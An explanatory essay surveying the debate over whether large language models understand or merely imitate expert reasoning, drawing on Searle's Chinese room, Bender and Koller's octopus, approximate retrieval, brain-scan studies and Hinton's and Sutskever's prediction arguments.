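# Do AI systems understand, or only imitate expert reasoning?

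## What it means to understand a problem, and how language models write about one

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that a company first trains to predict text and then trains further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When asked about a tax dispute, a chest pain or a step in a physics derivation, it writes several paragraphs with the vocabulary and caveats a specialist would use. The analysis is often sound, but sometimes the reasoning is wrong in a way that a reader from outside the field is unlikely to notice. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree over whether such systems understand what they write about or only imitate people who do, and they still disagree now that models are much stronger.

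### Answer, explanation, appraisal and process

Someone who takes a problem to an expert may want a right answer, and may also want a good explanation of why it is right, one they can follow and use. Both depend on appraisal, which means judging what the problem is, whether it is well posed, what matters in it and how good a proposed answer is. People usually also assume that a process connects these, so that the expert reached the answer because of the appraisal and the reasons given, and did not add the reasons afterwards. Good human experts mostly combine the answer, explanation, appraisal and connecting process, so few people ask for them separately.

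An example from arithmetic shows how someone can write fluently about a problem without understanding it. Suppose someone asks for a proof that n² + n + 41 is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) for every whole number n. The first values are 41, 43, 47, 53, 61 and 71, and the values stay prime up to n = 39. A fluent writer can produce a proof. The expression equals n(n + 1) + 41. Since n(n + 1) is always even, adding 41 gives an odd number, so 2 never divides it. Dividing n(n + 1) by 3 leaves a remainder of 0 or 2, and 41 leaves 2, so the total leaves 2 or 1 and 3 never divides it either. The same goes for 5 and 7. The writer concludes that the pattern continues, so no smaller prime ever divides the expression and it is always prime.

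Every step of that is correct except the last. The pattern does hold for all primes below 41, which explains the long run of prime values. A composite number with no prime factor below 41 must be at least 41², or 1681, and the expression stays under 1681 until n reaches 40. At n = 40 it equals 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false.

So the right answer is "false", but a writer can reach it by bad reasoning, for instance by offering n = 10 as the counterexample, when n = 10 gives 151, a prime. The bogus proof has the opposite fault, because it argues clearly, and mostly from true statements, for a false claim. A good explanation would point out that 41 is a factor of both terms when n + 1 equals 41.

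Appraisal starts earlier, with the word "prove", which presupposes that a proof exists. A competent reader tests that assumption before writing one. An experienced mathematician would doubt the request immediately, even without finding the number 40, because no non-constant polynomial with whole-number coefficients gives only primes. Appraisal also includes marking other people's work. If one marker fails the bogus proof because of "continuing in this manner" and another because of the step about 3, only the first has judged it correctly.

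The process is harder to see. Two people may both reply that n = 40 gives 41², in the same words, when one worked it out from the structure of the expression and the other remembered it from a textbook. The difference shows when the problem changes. If 17 replaces 41, the first person sees at once that n = 16 gives 17², and that for any whole number c above 1 the expression n² + n + c fails to give a prime at n = c − 1. The second person has to rely on a published answer to the new case. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes this as performance without competence in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), and gives the example of a student who has memorised a textbook solution and cannot do a slightly different version. The expression n² + n + 41 is so famous that it was very probably in any current model's training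 text, so a correct reply is weak evidence of anything beyond memory.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a model's good answers in the past are not enough to justify trusting it on a new case. They describe a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing case and gets an intriguing diagnosis. The doctor can't tell whether to trust it from the model's 95% score on a diagnostic test, since a model can earn a high score partly by relying on superficial cues. The model's record on similar patients is less helpful than it seems, because which patients count as similar depends on the disease, which the doctor is still trying to identify. Only something that persists from case to case can justify trust in a new one, so they conclude that one has to look at how the model produces its output.

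Solving a major research problem leaves the same question open. In 2026 an AI model solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by joining two parts of mathematics that people had not connected in that way. In the Quanta Magazine conversation, Mitchell counts this as creative. Nobody in the conversation disputes the model's answer, but Mitchell also wants to know how many wrong paths it went down and how it recognised the right one.

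### What philosophers mean by understanding

A person can know a fact with little effort and without connecting it to anything else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, someone can know that it is raining by opening their eyes and still have no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more work and involves seeing how things are connected. Even understanding a spilled cup of coffee means connecting the spill with something else, such as a knee that jostled the table. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm asks what a person gains by going from knowing that the coffee spilled to understanding why. He starts from an answer with roots in Aristotle, that the person gains knowledge of the cause.

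Knowing the cause of something may not be enough to understand it, though. Bradford Skow gives the example of someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it was put in acid, but still does not understand why it turned red. Grimm has replied that requiring people to know the underlying mechanism would rule out most everyday understanding, since people understand why chopping an onion makes their eyes water without knowing the mechanism. Part of the dispute is about how much understanding to require, and the same question arises whenever someone designs a test of whether a machine understands.

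In other work, Grimm describes grasping how something works as having a kind of map of which parts depend on which, and being able to anticipate how a change in one part will or won't affect the others. Alison Hills describes understanding in terms of "cognitive control". Someone can accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. To understand why it is right, they must be able to work with that relation and draw further inferences from it. The counterexample at n = 40 illustrates the difference. A pupil who learns it from a teacher knows that the claim is false, and one who can also say what happens when 17 replaces 41 understands why.

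Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, which depends on what a person can do with a theory. Earlier philosophers of science, above all Carl Hempel, had distrusted the notion of understanding because a poor explanation can also produce that feeling. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) gives the criterion de Regt developed with Dennis Dieks, that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) builds on de Regt to argue that using an explanation requires reasoning about what would happen under other conditions, so an examiner can probe understanding with "what if" questions.

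Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation, and that it requires no special abilities beyond the ordinary ones scientists use whenever they test hypotheses. On this view, explaining and understanding are more closely related, although knowing an explanation still takes more than reciting one.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats understanding as having a mental model of some domain that helps in predicting it, and explaining as a social act by which one agent tries to pass such a model to another. By these definitions, an agent could explain something well without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann observe that when a person explains something well, others can fairly presume that the person will also predict, diagnose and reason about alternatives well. They argue that this inference is no longer reliable for language models, because many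 mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output in parallel, and the ones that produce a good explanation need not be the ones at work when the model applies it. People can also misjudge their own understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that they often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken.

Whether a system understands is a separate question from whether it is conscious. De Regt's kind of understanding does not depend on subjective awareness, according to the notes for the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, so he and his colleagues could begin work on a common benchmark for humans and machines. *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential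 understanding that humans have and, it argues, models lack. Researchers can study functional understanding with experiments without settling whether the system has subjective experience.

### How models come to write as experts do

Language models are trained in stages, and each stage rewards something different. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the first. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"). The network turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers based on the text before it, so that "bat" loses its association with animals if "baseball" came earlier. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, and repeats this over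 enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet.

Competent people wrote much of the text that language models are trained on, including textbooks, court judgments, case reports and journal articles. A network that predicts this text well must pick up its vocabulary, order of argument and tone. Following the subject matter would also help with prediction, and how far networks learn to do so is one of the main points in dispute. Training rewards likely continuations, and after "Prove that" and a statement, the usual continuation is a proof, whether or not the statement is true.

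A network at this stage continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of instructions and suitable replies, and then on human preferences. Raters compare or label the model's outputs, and further training makes the kinds of reply they prefer more common. Raters can easily tell whether a reply is clear, complete and polite, but it is harder for them to tell whether it is correct, especially outside their own field. As a result, this stage directly encourages explanations that look good. It also affects how confident the model sounds.

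The third stage depends on checkable tasks, whose answers can be tested easily and reliably, for example by running code or checking a proof by computer. The method is reinforcement learning, or training by reward: the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the kinds of output that led to correct answers more likely. Before answering, the model writes intermediate text, called its chain of thought, and a model trained to do this is called a reasoning model. Keller and Eisenmann cite DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as their example and report that the intermediate text improves results on various tasks involving logic and relations. In the simplest version of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer, not on the steps. If trying one approach, noticing a mistake and starting again leads to more correct answers,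 the model will learn to write that way more often.

Reinforcement learning also helps to turn models into agents. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a computer. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the model continues from the result, which it receives as text. Given the request about n² + n + 41, an agent could write a short program that tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would reach 1681 on the forty-first value. The agent would then have the right answer and solid evidence for it, but only if something had led it to test the claim before trying to prove it.

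Training gives the least direct help with that last condition, appraising the problem. Answer keys reward right answers, and raters reward explanations they like. Appraisal is rewarded only indirectly, because a model that misjudges a problem will usually get it wrong. But when a problem comes with an answer key, somebody has usually already found it worth asking and posed it properly. Questions with a false premise or no agreed answer are harder to turn into a reward.

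### Abilities, processes and meaning

When asked in the Quanta Magazine conversation what would count as evidence that an AI system understands, Mitchell said that "understanding" has too many meanings and recalled a philosopher's talk that divided it into 25 types. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that people in this debate often disagree less about what the systems do than about which criteria understanding requires. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues propose treating understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so that anyone making a claim about understanding has to specify the system, the target and the relation.

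Most of the debate about whether AI systems understand concerns three questions. The first is whether the system can solve the problem, explain it, assess it and cope when the details change. The second is whether it succeeds by using internal representations that mirror the structure of the subject, or by something shallower. Keller and Eisenmann explain that a machine may count as understanding if only its abilities matter, but not if a suitable internal model is required. The third is whether words can mean anything to a system that lacks the right connection to perception and action.

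Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. *Six misconceptions about large language models* says that models have rich internal representations and show substantial transfer between domains, but denies that they have human-like understanding. Someone could also believe that a model will find the flaw in a false theorem faster than most mathematicians, doubt that its written steps show how it found the flaw, and have no view on whether the number 41 means anything to it.

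## The case that language models only imitate understanding

The best-known argument against machine understanding is about forty years older than ChatGPT, and its author grants that the machine's answers are perfect. Later critics concede less. Some argue that text alone cannot teach a model what words mean, others that models lack whole parts of human judgement, or that what looks like reasoning is closer to recall. These arguments lead to quite different predictions, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

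### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) disputed supporters' claim that a program written by Roger Schank's group at Yale to answer questions about short stories literally understood them. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a program of this kind answers no, although the story doesn't say.

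Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching symbols by shape alone. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. He does not know that the symbols he receives are questions about a story and the ones he returns are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing either.

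The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to two premises. The first is that if running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would come to understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run it without understanding Chinese, so running a program is not enough. Searle accepted that some machines can think, since he counted brains as machines. But he held that understanding depends on the causal powers of a machine's physical material, and that a program, which can run on almost anything, does not supply them.

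The most common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle looked for understanding in the wrong place. The man is one component, like the processor in a computer, and any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not know that a certain symbol refers to hamburgers. Ned Block and David Cole replied that this would be more like having two people in one head, so the English speaker's ignorance would not show that nobody there understood Chinese. Jack Copeland compared it to catching a cricket ball, where parts of the brain solve equations that the catcher may be unable to solve. Searle also thought the systems reply would mean that absurdly many things understand. If the right inputs, outputs and program were enough, he said,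 his stomach would count as understanding something too.

Searle's argument depends on whether his own failure to notice any understanding of Chinese is good evidence that there is none. His example of a man with a rulebook also badly understates the scale of a language model's computation. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, and a person doing one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. We have very little basis for intuitions about what such a person would understand. Searle could answer that scale makes no difference to the principle, which follows from his premises.

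Searle gave a similar answer to people who wanted to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Some of the symbols entering the room would now come from the camera, and some of those leaving it would drive the motors, but the man inside would still be matching shapes. The same answer could be given about present-day agents, which receive images and the results of their commands as numbers. Because Searle allows for perfect behaviour, no test result could count against his argument, and the argument can't help a patient judge whether a model's diagnosis is sound.

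### Form without meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, and that this has consequences for its behaviour. The paper uses "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. It defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker might use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering the right i. These intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Because text contains only form, the paper argues, a model trained on it has nothing from which to learn how expressions pair with intents, however much text it is given.

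Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a very clever octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies well, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to write that sort of thing and A reads sense into it. Then a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus fails because it cannot connect the words "stick" and "bear" with the things they refer to. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it A's message about the bear.

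A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) focused more on the reader in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, arguing that people make sense of text by imagining who wrote it and what the writer intended, even when nobody intended anything. They described a language model as stringing together forms from its training data based on how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). As evidence, they cited experiments in which models did well on language tests until researchers removed accidental cues from the questions. Bender and Koller describe one such case, in which a model called BERT fell to chance-level performance on a test of argument comprehension. Those experiments used models from 2018 and 2019, so they don't establish how current models behave.

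The best reply is that people write about the world, so the arrangement of their words carries some of the world's structure. Suppose someone receives a table of the straight-line distances between fifty towns, with the names in an unknown script. They can draw an accurate map from the numbers alone. They won't know where on Earth it belongs, and it may be a mirror image, but they can correctly say which towns lie between which others. If they then learn the locations of three towns that are not in a line, they can work out where all the others are. Bender and Koller could fairly say that the names referred to nothing for the mapmaker until that point. Still, the mapmaker had already learned a lot about the region, and needed very little outside information to match the map to real places.

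Bender and Koller's argument covers systems trained only to predict text. They accept that other data could teach a system some meaning, such as photographs paired with descriptions, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs. Developers now train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code. Strictly speaking, the argument does not apply to those models, although a defender can say that such data links words to the world only weakly.

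Bender and Koller also considered systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without paired sentences. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as those that learn from paired translations, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. They added that one could instead conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. A critic can say this of any task once a machine does it well, but a critic who always says it no longer predicts what models will fail to do and holds something like Searle's position.

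### Seven differences from human judgement

In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body, only read millions of patient reports. The doctor's explanations have the right vocabulary and cadence, but most patients would lose confidence if they found out. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) develops this intuition into a list of seven differences.

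| Difference | People | Language models, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Begin from perception, a body and a social setting | Begin from text |
| Parsing | See situations with objects, agents and intentions | Cut strings into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on remembered events, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Draw on statistical associations between words |
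| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason with causal models and "what if" questions | Rely on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Monitor their own uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Have no such monitor and must always produce an output |
| Value | Have commitments and a stake in being right | Predict the next token |

They support the list by describing text generation formally as a random walk on a graph of tokens. Each step goes to a token w with probability P(w | c), where the context c is the text so far. The procedure favours likely continuations and has no separate step that favours true ones.

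The random-walk description is accurate, but it doesn't specify how the network computes P. It would fit a person who works out 41² as well as one who remembers the answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible contexts of just ten tokens, and almost none of them occurred in the training text. The network therefore cannot look up most of the probabilities and has to compute them from something more general. The two sides disagree about whether that includes a model of the subject.

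Some of the seven differences fit a text-only chatbot better than they fit a newer agent. An agent that takes in screenshots, runs commands and receives error messages gets information from outside its training text, and the results can contradict its predictions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that a model with image or audio input receives ready-made numerical codes and does not explore with a body, which is still true of agents that work on a computer. Agents can also keep dated notes of what they have done, though this is very different from a childhood spent handling objects. Models still use tokenisation, but it is an odd thing to compare with human perception, because it happens before the network processes the text and corresponds more closely to what the retina does than to seeing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the example of a tokeniser that splits "therapist" into "the"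 and "rapist", which is weak evidence about what the network's later layers do.

Causality and metacognition matter most for appraisal, and here the paper's claims are stronger than its evidence. It cites a substantial drop in performance when researchers asked models about unseen or hypothetical causal relations. That finding concerns particular models and does not show that the design rules out causal reasoning. An agent can also change one line of a program, run it again and compare the results, which gives it causal evidence that correlations in text do not. On metacognition, a model can say "I don't know" or ask for a missing blood test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard such replies as mere phrases with no internal signal of confidence behind them. Yet they also propose testing when a system expresses uncertainty, asks for information or declines to answer, and such tests would make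 little sense if every system had to fail them.

Newer agents differ from people most plainly in motivation and value. If a patient follows an agent's bad advice, the patient suffers the consequences. This is a good reason to keep a person responsible for the decision, but it has less to do with whether the advice is correct. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that models can be right, but say their objection, which they sum up as "epistemia", would stand even if the answers were accurate and well calibrated. They also write that leading models now routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Bender and Koller had expected a system that learned from form alone to fail a sensitive enough version of that test.

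Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, make a narrower claim about text-only models. They start from abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a possible cause. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may suppose that it rained, but a sprinkler would explain it too, so a careful person looks for evidence of which it was. Floridi and colleagues hold that language models, trained on many explanations, can generate another that fits the pattern but do not check it against reality. If other software supplies the check, they say, that proves the model does not do the checking itself.

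That last step seems too quick. Scientists rely on instruments too, and their skill lies in choosing what to measure and interpreting the result. In many agents, the model does both. If it picks a test that could refute its own hypothesis, and drops the hypothesis when the test does refute it, then the model is doing the checking itself instead of leaving it to outsiders. How reliably agents do this has to be determined by experiment.

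### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who has a background in planning algorithms, hypothesizes that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*).

During training, the network converts a huge amount of text, including worked solutions, into numerical codes, with similar items close together. A new problem gets a code near those of similar problems, and the model produces a continuation like the ones that followed them. It can combine pieces of several texts instead of copying one. The chain of thought adds more text to the context, which makes a useful continuation more likely. Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where related words may help but it hardly matters what they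 are. He doubts that a model describes a real procedure before answering, because, given how developers train these models, that would be much harder than guessing the answer.

Someone might ask a model to prove that n² + n + 17 is always prime, which is false. The model's training data probably includes discussions of the famous version, n² + n + 41, which fails at n = 40. The model could follow the same argument, substitute 16 for 40, and correctly get 17², which isn't prime. A person who understood the general rule would give the same answer, so distinguishing imitation from understanding would take a problem much less like the familiar one.

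If the hypothesis is right, a model's answer could be correct even when the intermediate text is wrong or meaningless, and some experiments with swapped or empty text have found this. Accuracy should also fall once a problem needs more steps than the training examples covered, even if each step is easy. By contrast, a person who has learned long multiplication can apply it to longer numbers, with more slips but no sudden collapse. Kambhampati calls the models' limit the "inference horizon" and thinks researchers at Apple observed it in 2025, when they reported that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain complexity.

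The imitation account would also explain why models do so well on checkable tasks. They are trained by reward on a vast number of such problems and learn what successful steps look like. When people use the model, ordinary software can also check its output. A system that is right one time in fifty is valuable to a programmer if tests reject the other forty-nine answers, but it would be dangerous to a patient who sees only one answer. On this account, success in mathematics and programming is poor evidence of how well models appraise answers in fields without such checks.

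Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses the Apple results as the product of a training quirk in obsolete models, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Quanta Magazine also reports that Tal Linzen's laboratory at New York University published results similar to Apple's, and that the researchers it interviewed accept that findings from smaller open models may not carry over to the newest ones. Nobody has a good measure of how far a problem lies from the training text, a difficulty that Bubeck does not raise. Without such a measure, a defender of the hypothesis can attribute any success to a nearby example and any failure to the lack of one. The hypothesis is most useful when it predicts where a model will fail, as the inference horizon does.

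### Comparing models with brains

If language models resemble people only in what they write, one might expect their internal representations to differ from people's. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) looked for such a difference using brain scans in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*. They wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. Sentences within a set share many words, but in some pairs the words change roles, so that "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" becomes "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner. The researchers measured how similar the brain activity was for every pair of sentences, then compared those similarities with the ones from eight transformers (the type of network behind language models) and eleven other models of meaning.

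The 918 pairs from within a set are the most informative because shared words are little help there. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's similarities matched the brain's perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. In the brain's language areas, the average correlation was −0.204 for a baseline that ignores word order, −0.045 for the five transformers in the main comparison, and 0.070 for a hybrid model that represents each role separately, such as who acted and what they acted on. The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. All these figures are small, and brain scans are noisy, but the difference between the hybrid and the transformers was statistically clear.

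Most of the transformers were older systems for turning sentences into numbers, and the most recent was a small version of Llama 3, so the study did not test the internal workings of current chatbots. The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were. On the same 918 pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, better than any other method they tried. The hybrid model relied on GPT-4 to label who did what to whom. Fodor and colleagues therefore stress that transformers do represent roles and can use them. They conclude that human-like use of language does not require human-like representations.

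Oddly, people's ratings of how similar the sentences were barely correlated with the brain activity, perhaps because the ratings came from different people doing a different task. A reviewer of an earlier version, *When word order matters*, pointed out that one transformer matched the brain best when the comparison covered all the sentences. The still earlier *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* reported that the internal activity of language models maps onto the responses of 102 people's brains to written sentences. But Fodor and colleagues note that even untrained transformers have scored high in some studies of this kind.

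A model's similarity to the brain can therefore help show whether it is a good theory of how people process sentences, but not whether it understands them. Anyone who defines understanding by what a system can do has no reason to require that it work as people do, and Searle would not have accepted even a perfect simulation of a Chinese speaker's neurons as understanding Chinese. People often infer that a model works as they do because it writes as they do, and the study is evidence against that inference.

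### Results the view has to explain

New mathematics is the hardest case to explain as approximate retrieval. The connection that solved Erdős's unit distance problem was new, so the model cannot have found it in its training text. The model might have retrieved the pieces, but that would not explain how it chose them and recognised that they fitted. Outside checking does not seem to explain it either. When Quanta Magazine asked whether proof-checking software had helped, Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans reason without such software. Kambhampati does not dispute the achievement. OpenAI has released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, so other researchers cannot study how the model reached the solution.

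A defender of the imitation view can reply that mathematics is where training supplies the most examples with checked answers, and expect much weaker results where answers are hard to check. Defenders also argue that strong results need not come from human-like reasoning. In the 1990s a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by brute-force search, which is nothing like how a grandmaster thinks. But the computer was not imitating grandmasters, and its method worked on positions that nobody had ever played. If language models turn out to have methods of that kind, they will be doing more than imitating people who reason, though critics will have been right that the models do not reason as people do.

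## The case that language models do understand, fully or in part

People who think that language models understand mostly accept the critics' account of how the models are made. Some expect understanding precisely because the models are trained to predict the next word, which critics cite as grounds for doubt. Others argue from what the models can do, whatever their training. A more cautious group studies the inside of the networks and finds that the models understand some things but do much by rote.

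### The argument from prediction

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern neural networks, grants that a language model is a kind of autocomplete. In Joshua Rothman's 2023 profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he argues that people who use the word dismissively have not thought about what very good autocomplete would take. Hinton says the only way to predict the next word really well is to understand what people are saying.

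Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the same case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. He argued that the statistics of a text depend on the world it describes and on the writer's thoughts and feelings, so a system that captures those statistics well enough must capture something about their causes. He called text "a projection of the world" in a conversation that month with the head of Nvidia, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). In his best-known example, which *predicting the next word leads to real understanding* repeats, a model has to predict the criminal's name when the detective announces it on the last page of a novel.

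If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, the training penalty is −log₂ p bits. Suppose eight suspects remain when the novel names the culprit. A model that can't tell them apart gives each a probability of 1/8 and incurs a penalty of 3 bits. A model that has worked out the crime and gives the culprit 90% incurs about 0.15 bits. The total penalty over the whole novel is roughly the size of the smallest file into which the model could compress it, which is why Sutskever talks about prediction and compression together.

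The same arithmetic shows how weak the pressure can be. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, solving the crime lowers the average penalty by less than 0.00003 bits per token. Learning grammar, the characters' names and the author's habits lowers it far more. Expert writing has the same imbalance. In a referee's report on the bogus proof about n² + n + 41, a few words state the verdict, and most of the rest would read much the same if the proof were sound. Hinton and Sutskever could reply that once a large enough model has made the easy gains, only the hard ones are left.

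Sutskever also argues that a model trained to predict people could surpass them. If it has learned what makes people write as they do, it might extrapolate to what someone wiser than any author in its training data would write.

### From "requires" to "has"

The argument is about what excellent prediction would require. To conclude that a particular model understands, one also has to show that predicting so well is impossible without understanding, and that the model does predict that well.

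A reader disputed the first of these in a comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023). The reader could find no reason for "that's the only way" and pointed out that the argument works equally well in reverse, since someone who starts from the premise that ChatGPT doesn't understand can conclude that good prediction doesn't need understanding. Gelman's own objection came from introspection. He says he often works like a chatbot in research meetings. A colleague describes a problem, it reminds him of an earlier one, and he suggests what helped then. That is useful, but sometimes he has to stop and work through the logic, which feels like a different activity.

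Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter, drawing on the psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, replied that people learn by working slowly through a chain of reasoning and later use the result as a quick association. Gelman's free association would then draw on years of earlier logic. A language model was trained on the results of many people's reasoning, but it is much less clear that it has gone through anything like that reasoning itself.

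In a classic thought experiment from 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible conversation that could fit into a certain length of time. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but it only looks things up, and Block concluded that it has no intelligence. If he is right, good answers do not logically guarantee understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that critics who describe language models as very large word-counters are in effect treating them as rough versions of Block's machine.

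Nobody could build the machine, because its list of conversations would be too long. If a conversation has 1,000 tokens, and only ten would be sensible at each point, the list needs 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Google's PaLM had 540 billion adjustable numbers, according to *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022). Even if each number could hold a whole conversation, PaLM would not have room for every conversation of twelve tokens, since that list would need 10¹² entries.

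Block was arguing that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, so his machine only has to be possible in principle. Hinton and Sutskever are talking about real networks, so size matters a great deal to their argument. A network that answers new questions, with storage far too small for a list of answers, must be exploiting regularities. Hinton and Sutskever can therefore weaken their claim from "the only way" to the only way that fits in a real network's storage. Even this is a little too strong, because a large collection of rough rules of thumb also takes up much less room than a list.

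Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which a network went from memorising answers to using a general rule. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network on addition around a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 gives 13. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible sums. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it had not seen, as one would expect from memorisation. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers disabled different parts of the network at different stages and found that a general method had developed alongside the memorised answers, and that accuracy jumped as training removed those answers. This happened only when training also penalised large weights, which discouraged memorising. Commercial models have room to keep many memorised answers as well as any general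 method they learn.

Sutskever has become more guarded about whether models predict well enough. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is compatible with his earlier argument if understanding comes in degrees and the models of 2025 had only part of it.

R&D World reports Hinton as saying that people understand language in much the same way as large language models do. The argument from prediction doesn't support a claim that strong, because a system could represent what a text is about without doing so as people do. The brain-scan study by Fodor's team suggests this is true of older and smaller models.

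### The argument from ability

Hinton also has a shorter argument, which CEOInterviews quotes in *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*. He says that nobody can answer a question without understanding it, and chatbots answer questions, so they must understand them. If he means that answering a question logically requires understanding it, Block's machine is a counterexample. The argument works better as a claim that answering questions is evidence of understanding, and two philosophers have developed that version at book length.

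Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the thesis that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France, or accepts a correction about who wrote a book. They argue that these abilities imply other mental states. On their view, anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it and therefore believes them. Answering is also an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals.

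They offer good answers as evidence of understanding and do not claim that understanding consists in giving them. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife, it is reasonable to think that Jones is the murderer, even though an innocent person could be found in the same position. Similarly, they think that Block's machine, the Chinese room and the octopus show only that evidence can mislead, which was already known. A sceptic has to name something that people have and models lack, and show that nothing can understand without it.

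Cappelen and Dever also object to two common ways of dismissing models. One is to say that a model is "just" autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton, but it is still worth a hundred dollars. The other is to infer from a model's strange mistakes that it has no mind, though children make plenty of strange mistakes too and nobody concludes that they have no minds.

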